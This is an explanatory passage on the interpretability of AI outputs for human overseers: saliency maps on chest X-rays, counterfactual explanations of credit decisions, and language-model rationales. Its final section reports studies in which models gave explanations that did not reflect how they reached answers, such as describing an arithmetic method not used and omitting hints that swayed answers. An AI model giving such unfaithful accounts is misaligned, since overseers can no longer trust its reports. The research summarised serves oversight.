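The simplest method, which *A Survey on Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Techniques* traces to Simonyan and colleagues, calculates how much the score would change if a pixel became slightly brighter:

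E(x) = ∂S/∂x

Here x is the image, S is the model's score for the finding, and ∂S/∂x is the gradient, the rate at which S changes with each pixel's value.

Suppose an image had only two pixels and the score were S = 3x₁ − 2x₂. The gradient is 3 for the first pixel and −2 for the second, however bright they are. If the first pixel is black (x₁ = 0), it adds nothing to this patient's score, but the map still shows it as the more important pixel. Many displays also drop the minus sign, so an area that counts against the finding looks the same as one that counts for it.

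Gradients can miss important pixels too. If a score rises with a pixel's brightness up to 1 and then levels off, the gradient at a brightness of 2 is zero, even though the pixel produced the whole score.

### Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients, from *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), solve this problem by starting from a baseline image x̄, typically all black, and moving towards the real image in small steps. The software averages the gradients along the way and multiplies the average by each pixel's difference from the baseline:

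E(x) = (x − x̄) × ∫₀¹ ∂S(x̄ + α(x − x̄))/∂x dα

The variable α runs from 0 (the baseline) to 1 (the real image). For the pixel with a brightness of 2, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second. The average gradient is 0.5, and multiplying it by the brightness of 2 gives 1, the pixel's full contribution.

The choice of baseline affects the result, as the choice of reference person does in SHAP. A pixel that is black in both the baseline and the input image gets a value of zero, even if the model depends on it heavily. This is a problem for a pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, because the air around the lung looks dark on an X-ray. The method's inventors acknowledge that it does not address interactions between inputs or the logic of the network. Disease usually appears as a pattern across many pixels, so a value for each pixel leaves much unexplained.

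### Grad-CAM

*Grad-CAM* (2016) introduced a method for convolutional networks that scores regions instead of pixels. These networks pass an image through layers of small filters. Each filter, or *channel*, produces a grid of numbers called activations, which are high wherever the filter's pattern occurs. The network learns these patterns during training, and the channels have no labels to identify them.

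The last of these grids is coarse. In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) used a network with a final grid of 10 × 10 cells for a 320-pixel image. Each cell covers 32 × 32 pixels, and the smooth patch on the screen is enlarged from these cells.

Grad-CAM works in three steps:

1. For each channel k, average the gradient of the score over all the cells in its grid. This gives the channel's weight, α_k = (1/Z) Σ ∂S/∂A_ij^k, where A_ij^k is the activation in row i and column j and Z is the number of cells.
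2. In each cell, multiply every channel's activation by the channel's weight and add up the results.
3. Replace negative totals with zero, so that the map is max(0, Σ α_k A^k).

Take a network with two channels whose weights are 0.8 and −0.3, and compare part of the lung with the corner of the X-ray, where the hospital has placed a label:

| Region | Channel 1 | Channel 2 | Total | Shown on the map |
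|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lung | 2 | 1 | 0.8 × 2 − 0.3 × 1 = 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Corner label | 0.5 | 4 | 0.8 × 0.5 − 0.3 × 4 = −0.8 | 0 |

The label counted against the finding, perhaps because the model had learned that the label usually appears on pictures of healthy patients. The map leaves the corner blank, so a radiologist checking whether the label affected the output would wrongly conclude that the model had ignored it.

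In many networks, the totals from step 2 show how much each region of the image raises or lowers the score. Chapagai and colleagues explain that if a network averages its final grids and feeds the averages into a single linear formula, the totals, calculated with that formula's weights, average out to the score minus a constant. If the image consisted of only the two regions above, the score would be the constant plus 0.25, the average of 1.3 and −0.8. Without the label's −0.8, it would be the constant plus 0.65. The label cancelled more than half of the evidence for the finding, but the map does not show this.

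Software usually stretches each saliency map to the full range of colours, so a weak finding can look as red as a strong one. The radiologist needs the model's score to tell them apart.

### The weight-randomisation test

Everything a network has learned is in its weights. If a developer replaces them with random numbers, the network loses what it learned about X-rays, and a map that explains the network should change. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* by randomising networks layer by layer, starting at the output, and comparing the maps at each stage with the originals. They used a large network for photographs and small ones for handwritten digits and pictures of clothes.

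Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed. Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, failed, as did Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies Guided Backpropagation's map by Grad-CAM's. Their maps barely changed even when all the weights were random, and closely resembled the output of an edge detector, which outlines sharp changes in brightness without using any model.

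In the integrated gradients maps, the signs of the values changed almost as soon as the researchers began randomising layers, but the outline of a bird in one photograph was still visible after they had randomised several blocks. The method multiplies gradients by the image, so the image remains visible in the map. A radiologist could therefore see the outline of a chest in a map even if the network had learned nothing about chests.

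In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues trained networks on shuffled labels, which is like assigning diagnoses to CT scans at random. The maps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed again, but Guided Backpropagation still highlighted most of the digit in each picture. Its maps looked plausible even though the network had only memorised random labels.

### Criticism of the test

Yona and Greenfeld (2021) argue in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that the choice of images can determine whether a saliency method passes a sanity check. A handwritten digit is the only object in its image, so even an untrained network may produce a map of the digit. Yona and Greenfeld built tasks in which only a known part of the image mattered. In one, each image combined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the answer. Trained networks produced maps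 of the espresso, while untrained networks produced maps of both objects, and Guided Backpropagation and plain gradients both passed. Chest X-rays may have the same problem as the digits, since a chest fills every image.

The scoring also favours noise, as Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) prove in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*. Random, uninformative maps get nearly the best possible result because two random patterns have little in common. The paper also shows that randomising the upper layers leaves the lower ones intact, so a faithful map should stay partly the same. If the lower layers don't respond to a lake in the background, for example, the whole network can't either. When the researchers blurred parts of the images and measured the effect on the output, Guided Backpropagation identified the influential parts much better than plain gradients did. They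 accept that a map should depend on the weights but reject using the test to rank methods.

*Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (Arun, Gaw and colleagues, 2020), which Adebayo co-authored, repeated the test on chest X-rays, and the verdicts also changed. A method passed if its maps before and after randomisation were less alike than the maps of two randomly chosen images.

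| Method | Adebayo and colleagues, everyday images | Arun and colleagues, pneumothorax | Arun and colleagues, pneumonia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradients | passed | failed | passed |
| Integrated gradients | mixed | failed | failed |
| Grad-CAM | passed | passed | passed |
| Guided Backpropagation | failed | passed | passed |
| Guided Grad-CAM | failed | passed | passed |

*Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that integrated gradients maps did change when the model's weights were randomized. A provider therefore can't rely on a published result and needs to run the test on its own model and images. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* treats passing as necessary but not sufficient, since a method can pass and still be useless for the overseer's task.

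### Heat maps and radiologists' markings

Researchers can test a heat map by checking whether it marks the same place as radiologists do when they locate an abnormality. In 2022, Adriel Saporta, Pranav Rajpurkar and colleagues tested seven methods this way for ten conditions on X-rays from Stanford Hospital. According to *Beyond Diagnosis* (2025), two radiologists drew the reference areas, and three others marked the same images to show how well humans agree. A map scored a hit if its brightest point fell inside the reference area. *In-Depth Evaluation of Saliency Maps for Interpreting Convolutional Neural Network Decisions* reports that Grad-CAM did best, but that all seven methods differed significantly from the human benchmark. Ridley, in *Solving the 'black box'*, quotes the team's conclusion that the maps are not yet reliable enough to validate individual clinical decisions.

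Chapagai and colleagues ran the same comparison with two newly trained models on 520 findings. Radiologists hit the reference area in 88.8% of cases. Grad-CAM did so in 57.5% for a convolutional network and 38.1% for a vision transformer, a newer type of network that splits the image into patches.

Arun and colleagues tested eight methods on two other collections of X-rays. They used a measure from 0 to 1 that rewards a map for covering the marked area and penalises it for highlighting anything else. For comparison, they trained other networks specifically to mark the abnormality, and they also averaged all the marked areas in their training and validation data into a single mask:

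| Condition | Eight heat-map methods | Same average mask for every patient | Network trained to mark the area |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax | 0.024 to 0.224 | 0.142 | 0.404 |
| Pneumonia | 0.160 to 0.519 | 0.465 | 0.596 |

Most heat maps were no better than the average mask, which contains no information about the patient. Only XRAI, which sums integrated gradients over whole regions, was significantly better for both conditions, but it failed the weight-randomisation test on both collections.

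Maps can also look accurate because an organ's position is predictable. In *Rethinking weakly supervised localization on chest radiographs*, Qiu (2026) drew a box around the hottest part of each map and compared it with boxes of the same size placed elsewhere. The criterion was lenient, requiring only a 10% overlap with the radiologist's box. A box fixed in one place met it for every enlarged heart, because hearts are always in roughly the same spot. Grad-CAM was reliably better than the boxes placed elsewhere on only two to four of the other seven findings, depending on the network and the measure of overlap. Radiologists were able to pass the same test on four to seven of seven or eight findings in the Stanford images.

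Newer results are better, but the maps still highlight large areas outside the lesions. *From Classification to Localization and Clinical Validation* (2026), a study from Thailand, reports that heat maps found 77.9% of the lesions in 4,549 cases marked by radiologists. The lowest rate for any condition was 63.6%, for pneumothorax. The maps found 83.4% of nodules, but only about 13% of the highlighted area lay on the nodule. Such a map can direct a radiologist to the right part of the lung but not outline the nodule. *DD-CAM* (2026) overlapped with radiologists' boxes 4.4 times as well as Grad-CAM, but its overlap was still only 0.263 on a scale from 0 to 1, and about 70% of what it highlighted lay outside the boxes.

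Saliency maps are even harder to get right for three-dimensional scans, because they must also highlight the right slice. In *Medical slice transformer for improved diagnosis and explainability on 3D medical images*, a radiologist judged 150 Grad-CAM maps from a standard network. Thirty-seven highlighted a slice containing the lesion, and none pointed to the lesion's core.

A map may differ from the radiologist's marking because it misrepresents the model, or because it correctly shows that the model relied on something else. Arun and colleagues mention chest tubes, which doctors insert to treat a pneumothorax. A model can learn to associate the tube with the diagnosis, and a faithful map would then highlight the tube, much of which may lie outside the marked area. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study on breast MRI, requires a map to show all the regions that substantially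 influence the output, and only those, whether or not they contain disease.

Qiu's own method shows that a heat map can agree more closely with radiologists and still be less faithful to the classifier. It multiplies the classifier's heat map by a second map, made by a network trained without diagnoses, that shows how unusual each patch looks compared with 1,000 other X-rays. The combined map found 64% of the marked areas at the 10% criterion, against 57% for Grad-CAM. But when Qiu covered patches of the image to test which ones affected the classifier's score, the combined map matched the results worst of the three methods tested. A provider that chose its maps only by their overlap with expert markings could therefore choose a more plausible but less faithful tool.

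### The right organ and the wrong diagnosis

Developers sometimes check only whether a saliency map highlights the right organ. *Weakly Supervised Pneumonia Localization from Chest X-Rays* (2025), for instance, calculates what share of the strongest activations lies within a rough outline of the lungs. A high share doesn't show that the diagnosis is right, but it makes it less likely that the model relied on a label in the corner of the image. However, Grad-CAM would not show a label that counted against the finding.

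Chapagai and colleagues tested this by training two models on X-rays from a US government hospital and applying them to new patients there, at Stanford and at two hospitals in Hanoi. Between 47% and 66% of the findings the models flagged were wrong. For each flagged finding, the researchers measured how concentrated the heat was on the chest. In the convolutional network, heat was typically about 1.6 times as dense on the chest as it would have been if spread evenly over the picture, for correct and wrong findings alike. The Grad-CAM maps had passed the weight-randomisation test.

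How Grad-CAM is calculated explains much of this. A confident false alarm requires a high score, and the map highlights the regions that raised the score, which for a chest X-ray model are usually in the chest. In the worked example, the lung region gets 1.3 because the first channel is active there. If that channel responds to any white patch, it will be just as active for fluid as for pneumonia. A radiologist who already suspects pneumonia may take the red patch as support, although it shows only that the model responded to the same white area.

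The map can also highlight the correct side of the chest because the model is responding to a chest tube. If a patient's lung has expanded again but the tube is still in place, a model that relies on tubes would report a pneumothorax that is no longer there, and the map would highlight the side where it used to be.

The model's own confidence was a better warning sign than the concentration of heat. In the Hanoi images, 56.6% of the convolutional network's flagged findings were wrong. The error rate was 42.1% in the half with the highest confidence and 50.3% in the half with the most concentrated heat. At the hospital that supplied the training data, choosing by heat was slightly worse than keeping every finding. Chapagai and colleagues also combined heat and confidence in one error detector, which they set up at the training hospital. Adding heat never raised the detector's AUC by more than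 0.011, and it lowered the AUC in Hanoi, where the relation between concentrated heat and correct findings had reversed.

The study reduced each map to one number and involved no radiologists. An experienced radiologist might notice things in a map that this number doesn't capture, and it would take trials with clinicians to find out. But in *Multimodal Attention-Aware Fusion for Diagnosing Distal Myopathy* (2025), a study of a muscle disease, none of the seven radiologists who assessed the maps agreed that they were specific.

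Heat maps help even less with missed findings, because many displays would add maps only to the findings the system flags. At Stanford, the convolutional network caught 0.8% of the cases of fluid in the lungs (oedema), down from 42.4% at the training hospital. It still ranked patients with oedema well above those without, but the cut-off from the training hospital did not suit Stanford. In the missed cases, a radiologist would have seen an X-ray with no warning and no highlighted area.

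### Better captions, signed maps and marking networks

A provider that keeps a heat map can reduce the risk of misreading with small changes. A caption such as "areas that raised the pneumonia score" is more accurate than "location of pneumonia". For Grad-CAM, the software can skip the third step and show evidence against the finding in a second colour, which would make the corner label in the example visible.

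It can also show maps for competing diagnoses. With the kind of network that Chapagai and colleagues used, the maps for all 14 findings come from one run of the model. If the maps for pneumonia and fluid cover the same area, the radiologist can see that this area doesn't help to decide between them.

If the aim is to show where the abnormality is, Arun and colleagues recommend using a network trained on areas that radiologists have marked instead of a saliency map, like the networks that scored 0.404 and 0.596 in their comparison. The network's marking is a separate output, so the provider can measure how often it is wrong and state the figure in the instructions for use. The marking doesn't explain the classifier's score and can contradict it. For example, a radiologist who sees "pneumonia, 81%" and no marked area has a reason to look again.

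## Counterfactual explanations and comparable cases

Attributions and heat maps describe what went into an output. A loan officer who sees applicant A's refusal may have the simpler question of which entry in the file would have to be different for the bank to grant the loan. A *counterfactual explanation*, which AESIA recommends to providers, answers this by stating a change in the input that would have changed the output. Software can find such a change without looking inside the model, by altering the file and running the model again.

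### The search for the nearest change

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, set out the method that much later work follows. In their example, a lender turns down an applicant with an income of £30,000 who would have got the loan with £45,000 and an otherwise identical file. An income of £90,000 would presumably have worked too, so the method looks for the altered file closest to the real one. It searches for the x′ that minimises

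λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here x is the real file, x′ the altered one, f(x′) the model's score for the altered file and y′ the score the applicant needs. The first term penalises missing that score, and the second penalises moving away from the real file. The software solves the problem repeatedly, raising λ each time, until the score is close enough to the target.

The distance d adds up the changes to all the inputs, after putting them on a common scale:

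d(x, x′) = Σ |x_k − x′_k| / MAD_k

MAD_k is the median absolute deviation of input k, a measure of how much it varies between people. Take five applicants with incomes of €20,000, €25,000, €30,000, €40,000 and €70,000. The median is €30,000 and the median distance from it, the MAD, is €10,000, so a raise of €5,000 counts as 0.5. If the highest earner made €700,000 instead, the MAD would still be €10,000.

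Adding up absolute differences also keeps explanations short. With squared differences, changing one input by two units adds 4 to the total, but changing two inputs by one unit each adds only 2, so the search spreads the change over many inputs. With absolute differences, both add 2, so the search can change only the input that affects the score most.

Wachter and colleagues compared distance measures on a small neural network that predicts law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grade average and entrance exam score. They asked what would give each student an average prediction. One student with a below-average prediction got three different answers:

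| | Grade average | Exam score |
|---|---|---|
| The student's real figures | 2.7 | 18.3 |
| Squared differences, no scaling | 8.4 | 20.6 |
| Squared differences, scaled by standard deviation | 2.9 | 34.1 |
| Absolute differences, scaled by MAD | 2.7 | 34.9 |

All three answers describe the same network correctly. The first is useless, because nobody can have a grade average of 8.4.

In the credit example, the software can try every change. Without the missed payment A's score is 19%, and without the high debt it is 24%, so either change reverses the refusal. Longer employment lowers the score only to 50%.

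Other applicants' files affect which of the two successful changes is "nearest". The MAD is zero for any yes/no input on which one answer is more common, so it cannot be used as a divisor. *Robust to Which Model Change?* (Kostrzewa and Zięba, 2026) uses the standard deviation in such cases. Suppose, as in the SHAP example, that 40% of past applicants have high debt and 20% have a missed payment. The standard deviations are 0.49 and 0.40, so the distance is 1/0.49 = 2.04 for removing the debt and 1/0.40 = 2.5 for removing the missed payment. The search picks the debt. At a bank where the two percentages were swapped, it would pick the missed payment, even with the same model and the same file for A.

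### What a single counterfactual hides

Suppose the screen shows only "Without the high debt, the bank would have granted the loan". The statement is true, but the officer may conclude that the debt was the only reason and ignore the missed payment. If the missed payment is a clerical error, the officer would then fail to catch it.

An input that a counterfactual leaves out may still have influenced the output. In the law school example, the nearest counterfactuals for the two black students included a change of race to white, which Wachter and colleagues treat as evidence that the predictions for those students depended on race. The MAD-scaled counterfactuals for the three white students didn't include race, though the same network had scored them. An officer therefore can't use a list of counterfactuals to show that a model doesn't discriminate. Wachter and colleagues think that large-scale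 statistical analysis is better suited to finding systematic bias.

They recommend showing several different counterfactuals. This is easy for the credit model, because the bank refuses people who have both high debt and a missed payment, and removing either is enough. But a model with 300 yes/no inputs has 300 single changes to try and 44,850 pairs. Single changes aren't always enough, either. If the bank's limit were 17% instead of 30%, none of the three would get A a loan, and a tool that tested one entry at a time would find no counterfactual.

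*Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) proves that this difficulty is general. One kind of counterfactual always exists, but there can be very many of them, especially when inputs take many values. A more concise kind may not exist for a given case. Computing either is generally intractable outside restricted settings such as yes/no inputs. An officer therefore sees the counterfactuals that a search happened to find, and the provider should label them "some changes that would have reversed the decision".

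### Possible worlds and achievable changes

Besides nearness, researchers usually require the altered file to be *plausible*, meaning that a real person could have it. Wachter and colleagues' first attempt gave students a race of 0.3 or −0.4, although only 0 and 1 were valid, so they restricted the search to those two values. Limiting each input to its observed range removes the crudest errors but still allows impossible combinations, such as a person with no loans and high monthly repayments.

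Counterfactuals are harder to use for images, because a change too small for a person to notice can make a neural network assign a picture to a different class. Such a change is formally a counterfactual, but a radiologist comparing the original and altered X-rays would learn nothing from it. Wachter and colleagues say that researchers need better ways to describe what real images look like before counterfactuals can reliably explain outputs for them.

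A counterfactual is *actionable* if the person could bring the change about. An applicant can pay off debt but can't undo a missed payment. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) shows that the best advice can also depend on the applicant's circumstances. Suppose an applicant would get credit with either $5,000 more income or six more months in the same job. If a raise would take six months of gruelling work, waiting is the better advice. If the applicant needs the money now and could move to a better-paid job, increasing income is the better advice.

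However, an applicant who follows the advice on income by changing jobs resets their length of employment, so they might be refused again. A counterfactual is *causally consistent* if it accounts for such side effects. Wachter and colleagues deliberately leave them out of their definition, which holds all other inputs constant. They argue that building an accurate causal model and explaining it to a layperson is extremely difficult, and that counterfactuals are useful without one.

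People can also change an entry in their file without changing what it is meant to measure. For example, A could borrow from a relative to pay off the bank debt. If the new loan isn't in the file, the model will give A 24%, even though A owes as much as before.

Besides the lack of causal links, Barocas and colleagues object that scaling by the spread of the data is somewhat arbitrary, since a year in the job might count the same as $5,000 of income in one lender's data and $10,000 in another's. It would be better to scale by how difficult each change is for the applicant, but this differs from person to person, and a lender would have to learn about people's health, family and plans to estimate it.

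The advice may also conflict with a person's other goals. Someone who wants to move to an employer with better health insurance is unlikely to stay in their current job because a lender recommended longer employment.

Some models also respond unevenly to changes in an input. One might favour applicants with two to four years in a job over those with five or more, so an applicant who exceeds the recommended figure can end up worse off. The lender also decides which interest rate the counterfactual aims for, and could choose the rate that suits the applicant or the one that earns the lender the most.

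### Counterfactuals after retraining

The lender may replace the model before the applicant has followed the advice. Suppose A pays off the debt, expecting a score of 24%, but the company has retrained the model and a missed payment now adds 22 points instead of 15. A's new score is 5 + 22 + 4 = 31%, and the bank refuses again. The other counterfactual would still have held, because without the missed payment the score is 19% under both models.

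Kostrzewa and Zięba measured how often counterfactuals stop working after a model changes. They trained five neural networks on each of four datasets, including one on home equity credit, and generated counterfactuals with eight methods. They then changed each network in eight ways, making 25 versions for each type of change, and checked whether the old counterfactuals still worked. The changes ranged from tiny adjustments of the network's weights to retraining on a new sample or from a different random starting point.

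On the breast cancer data, 96% of the counterfactuals from Wachter and colleagues' method remained valid after the tiny adjustments, but only 50% remained valid after retraining from a new starting point. Across the datasets, such retraining changed fewer than 5% of the networks' predictions. Counterfactuals are much more fragile than ordinary predictions because the search stops as soon as the result flips, which leaves the altered case just past the decision boundary.

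Some methods mathematically guarantee stability, but only under the kind of change they assume. One of them, APΔS, kept 94% of its breast cancer counterfactuals valid under small weight adjustments but only 11% after training from a new starting point. Other methods held up well, including RobX, which looks for points where the model's output stays stable when the inputs shift slightly. It kept at least 99.4% of its counterfactuals valid for every dataset and type of change.

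More stable counterfactuals are generally further from the original case. On all four datasets, the method with the nearest counterfactuals was not the most robust. *A Probabilistic Consensus-Driven Approach for Robust Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) lets the provider adjust this trade-off by setting the average probability of the desired result that a group of models must give. Raising it moves the counterfactual further from the decision boundary. An applicant who gets the safer advice might have to pay off €8,000 of debt when €5,000 would satisfy today's model.

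According to Barocas and colleagues, Wachter and colleagues have proposed another solution, which is for the law to treat the counterfactual as a promise. An applicant who makes the change would get the loan whatever the new model's score. In the example, the bank would have to lend to A at 31%, slightly above its limit. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) warns that explanations valid for only one trained model can mislead people and undermine trust. At a minimum, a provider should state which version of the model a counterfactual refers to and generate new counterfactuals after each update.

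### The officer's question and the applicant's

Most of these requirements serve applicants, because Wachter and colleagues wrote for people whose data the system processes and who want to understand a decision, contest it or get a better one next time. Some of the requirements are unhelpful to an overseer who has to judge the output.

Actionability is the clearest case. A tool that shows only what A can still change would leave out the missed payment, because it lies in the past. But the missed payment is the most useful entry for the officer, since the refusal depends on it and a phone call might show that the record is wrong. The same goes for age, sex or postcode. Barocas and colleagues warn that counterfactuals chosen for being easy to act on might conceal that a decision depended on something like race, and mislead people into thinking that they controlled the outcome. An officer who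 saw only actionable changes would have no reason to question such a decision.

The officer also does not need causally consistent counterfactuals when checking a file for errors. If a clerk recorded someone else's missed payment under A's name, correcting it changes nothing else about A. Wachter and colleagues treat inputs as independent partly for this reason, since they want people to use counterfactuals to look for relevant mistakes in their data. An unrealistic counterfactual can therefore help the officer choose which entries to verify, though it would be bad advice to an applicant.

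The officer cannot tell from a counterfactual whether the score is right. If applicants with scores near 54% actually default 35% of the time, as in the earlier example, the statement "without the missed payment, 19%" does not show this error, and the 19% may be wrong as well.

A counterfactual, like the asthma pattern in the pneumonia model, is not medical advice. Wachter and colleagues trained a network to predict diabetes risk. In one counterfactual, a patient would have scored 0.51 if her insulin level two hours after a test had been 154.3. Her doctor could reasonably repeat the test, but could not conclude from this that lowering her insulin would protect her from diabetes.

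The approach in US credit law may suit overseers better. Barocas and colleagues explain that US lenders must give the actual principal reasons for a refusal, usually no more than four. One officially suggested method compares the applicant with people at or slightly above the pass mark and names the factors on which the applicant falls furthest short. In the credit example, the successful applicants closest to the limit (24%) have a missed payment and short employment but no high debt, so this method would name A's debt. The comparison is meant to justify the decision, whereas a counterfactual shows what could change it. The method is still selective, though, and here would omit the missed payment.

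If the screen lets an officer change any entry and see the new score, the officer doesn't have to rely on someone else's selection of counterfactuals. Barocas and colleagues point out that lenders hesitate to give the public such tools, because people could work out the model with enough experiments. A bank's own staff pose less of a risk, and the provider can limit access by contract. The tool also suits the officer's work, since doubts usually concern a particular entry, such as an income figure that may be out of date.

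### The Dun & Bradstreet judgment

The highest EU court has considered explanations of this kind in a case from Austria. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet found her not creditworthy. An Austrian court ruled that the agency had failed to give her "meaningful information about the logic involved", which Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR requires for automated decisions. The court that had to enforce the ruling asked what the agency must disclose. The court's expert wanted the mathematical formula, the value the customer got for each factor and the intervals behind those values.

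The Court of Justice of the European Union held in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) that the data subject had a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not be concise and intelligible enough. The Austrian court could find it sufficient, for example, to tell her how far a variation in her data "would have led to a different result".

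This supports the use of counterfactuals but doesn't require it, and the judges left it to the national court to decide whether counterfactuals suffice. The Court of Justice of the European Union's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), likewise says only that such information "could in particular be appropriate".

The judgment interprets a right that the GDPR gives to data subjects, for decisions based solely on automated processing. It doesn't interpret Article 14 of the AI Act, so a provider can't cite it as proof that a few counterfactuals enable an overseer to interpret an output correctly. Overseers may also be able to use explanations that data subjects can't, since a trained loan officer can use a formula that would confuse most customers.

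In the case, the agency gave the customer information suggesting that she had very good credit standing, while the assessment behind the refusal reached the opposite conclusion. The Court said that the agency must explain the procedure it actually used. Software that runs counterfactuals on a simplified copy of the model could cause a similar mismatch on an officer's screen, so the provider should run them on the model that produced the score.

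Germany's Federal Court of Justice has since required more than counterfactual variations. It ruled on 21 October 2026 that the credit bureau SCHUFA must explain how it rated each type of data and weighed the ratings against each other if its score really decided whether a business would deal with someone, as Rijo (2026) reports in *SCHUFA loses blanket trade secret defence at Germany's top civil court*.

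### Similar past cases

A tool can also show the officer real applicants instead of an imaginary one. Beside A's 54%, the screen might list the five most similar past borrowers and what happened to their loans. The most similar person who got the opposite result is also a counterfactual, and a plausible one because the file is real. Kostrzewa and Zięba tested this approach. Its counterfactuals were about as far from the original files as those of the robust methods. They stayed valid after model changes nearly as often on the breast cancer data, but 12 to 18 percentage points less often on the other three datasets.

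Similar cases help the officer decide how far to rely on a score. They don't show what the model responded to, unless the model itself works by comparing cases.

Five cases are also a very small sample. In the bank's records, 70 of the 200 borrowers with scores around 54% defaulted. If the software in effect draws five from this group at random, there is a 12% chance that none of them defaulted and a 24% chance that at least three did. Two officers with nearly identical applicants could therefore see opposite evidence. The display should show the whole group's default rate next to the individual cases.

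The bank's refusals also distort its records. The only new borrowers like A will be those an officer made an exception for, perhaps because they had a guarantor. If all of them repaid, that is little evidence of whether A would.

The similarity measure can mislead in the same way as the distance in a counterfactual search. Suppose the records contain nobody exactly like A. Half of past applicants have short employment, so the standard deviation of that feature is 0.5. A person who differs from A only in having longer employment is therefore at a distance of 2, and a person who differs only in having no high debt is at 2.04. The software would treat the two as almost equally similar to A, though the model gives the first a 50% risk and the second 24%. An officer who saw that the second person had repaid might wrongly take this as a reason to doubt A's refusal.

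The company could define similarity by the model's score, but then people with little in common can match. For example, an applicant with high debt and short employment might score 19%, and one whose only problem is a missed payment might score 20%. For images, software often compares the patterns that a network computes internally. If the network has learned to rely on a label in the corner of an X-ray, the "similar" images may share the label and not the disease. A radiologist could notice this from the images, but not from a list of their diagnoses.

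Real cases used for comparison contain other people's data. The expert in the Dun & Bradstreet case also wanted the agency to give the customer a list of scores from the six months before and after hers, so that she could check her own. The Court held that if a company thinks the information contains protected data about others, it must give that information to the supervisory authority or a court, which then weighs the interests. A bank's officers may be entitled to see past loan files, but they can't simply pass them on to an applicant.

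### Prototypes

A *prototype* is a typical example of a group, and a tool can show prototypes in place of individual records. Some models score each new case by comparing it with a set of prototypes, so the prototypes are part of the calculation. For other models, a separate program picks the prototypes afterwards. These summarise the data but do not show how the model reached its score.

A prototype doesn't show how varied its group is. The software company might present "high debt and a missed payment" as the typical defaulter because that combination has the highest default rate. But 130 of the 200 borrowers with that combination repaid. Of the 206 borrowers in the records who defaulted, 136 had lower scores and didn't fit the description.

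## Explanations written by language models

A language model can explain an output in ordinary sentences, without numbers, coloured maps or other people's files. It learns from large amounts of text to continue a text one piece at a time. Some hiring tools use a language model to rank applicants. Next to the ranking, a recruiter might read, "Candidate B is ahead of candidate C because she has managed larger teams." The recruiter needs no training to understand this sentence, but it may give the wrong reason for the ranking, even if B has managed larger teams.

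### Reasons that did not produce the ranking

Suppose the tool sends both CVs to the model, gets a ranking and then prompts it for the reasons. The model continues a text that contains the CVs, the ranking and the question. It is likely to write the kind of reason recruiters usually give, with details from B's CV. If C had come first, the model could have written an equally good explanation for that ranking.

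Candidate B may rank higher for a reason no recruiter would give, such as her CV appearing first in the file. The recruiter can discover this by swapping the CVs and rerunning the ranking, but not by reading the model's explanation.

In some hiring tools, one program ranks the applicants and another writes the reasons. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) describes hiring systems as a chain of steps. The system extracts facts from the CVs and turns the text into lists of numbers. It then either measures how close an applicant's numbers are to those of the job description or asks a language model for a rating. If the score comes from the comparison, a language model's later explanation is a guess about how another program produced it.

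In 2025, Anthropic researchers found a mismatch of this kind when they traced the calculations inside the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku. To add 36 and 59, the model used two paths at once. One estimated the size of the sum, the other worked out its last digit, and together they gave 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the school method of adding 6 and 9 and carrying the 1. That method is valid, but the model hadn't used it. The researchers noticed only because they could look inside the model, which a provider that rents a model from another company usually can't do.

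### Reasoning before the answer

A rationale that the model writes after the ranking is a post-hoc explanation and can't have influenced the result. Reasoning that it writes before the ranking, called a chain of thought, can influence the result because it becomes part of the text from which the model continues. Reasoning models, which developers train to write at length before they answer, depend on chains of thought for much of their ability in mathematics and science.

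Researchers test whether a model's written reasoning affects its answer by cutting the reasoning off halfway, deleting a step or inserting a mistake, and checking whether the answer changes. If the answer is the same with half the reasoning, the second half did not affect it. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites evidence that reasoning is often "performative", meaning that the model keeps writing long after it has settled on an answer. It also cites two studies that found reasoning more faithful when the model needs it to do the task.

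*From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) likewise links the role of written reasoning to the difficulty of the task. A model has to write down the several steps needed to work out a tax bill, but it may be able to prefer one CV to another without writing any. The paragraphs a recruiter reads about leadership and team size may then have played no part in the ranking.

### The hint test

Most evidence on the faithfulness of written reasoning comes from one kind of experiment:

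1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again, with a cue in the prompt that points to one particular wrong answer.
3. Keep only the cases in which the model switched to that answer, since the cue evidently influenced them.
4. Check whether the written reasoning in these cases mentions the cue.

The *faithfulness rate* is the share of these cases in which the reasoning mentions the cue. In a hiring tool, the cue could be the sentence "The head of department knows candidate C". If adding this sentence moves C to first place but the reasoning discusses only C's qualifications, the reasoning omits the cause of the change.

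In 2023, Turpin and colleagues introduced a test of whether models' explanations reveal what influenced their answers. They added cues to prompts, such as an answer that an authority supposedly favoured, and found that the cues changed models' answers without being mentioned in the explanations. In 2025, Anthropic applied the test to two reasoning models with six kinds of cue. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the cue in 25% of the cases where it had influenced the answer, and DeepSeek-R1's did so in 39%. Unfaithful reasoning, which left out the cue, was longer than faithful reasoning, so a detailed explanation was not evidence of a faithful one.

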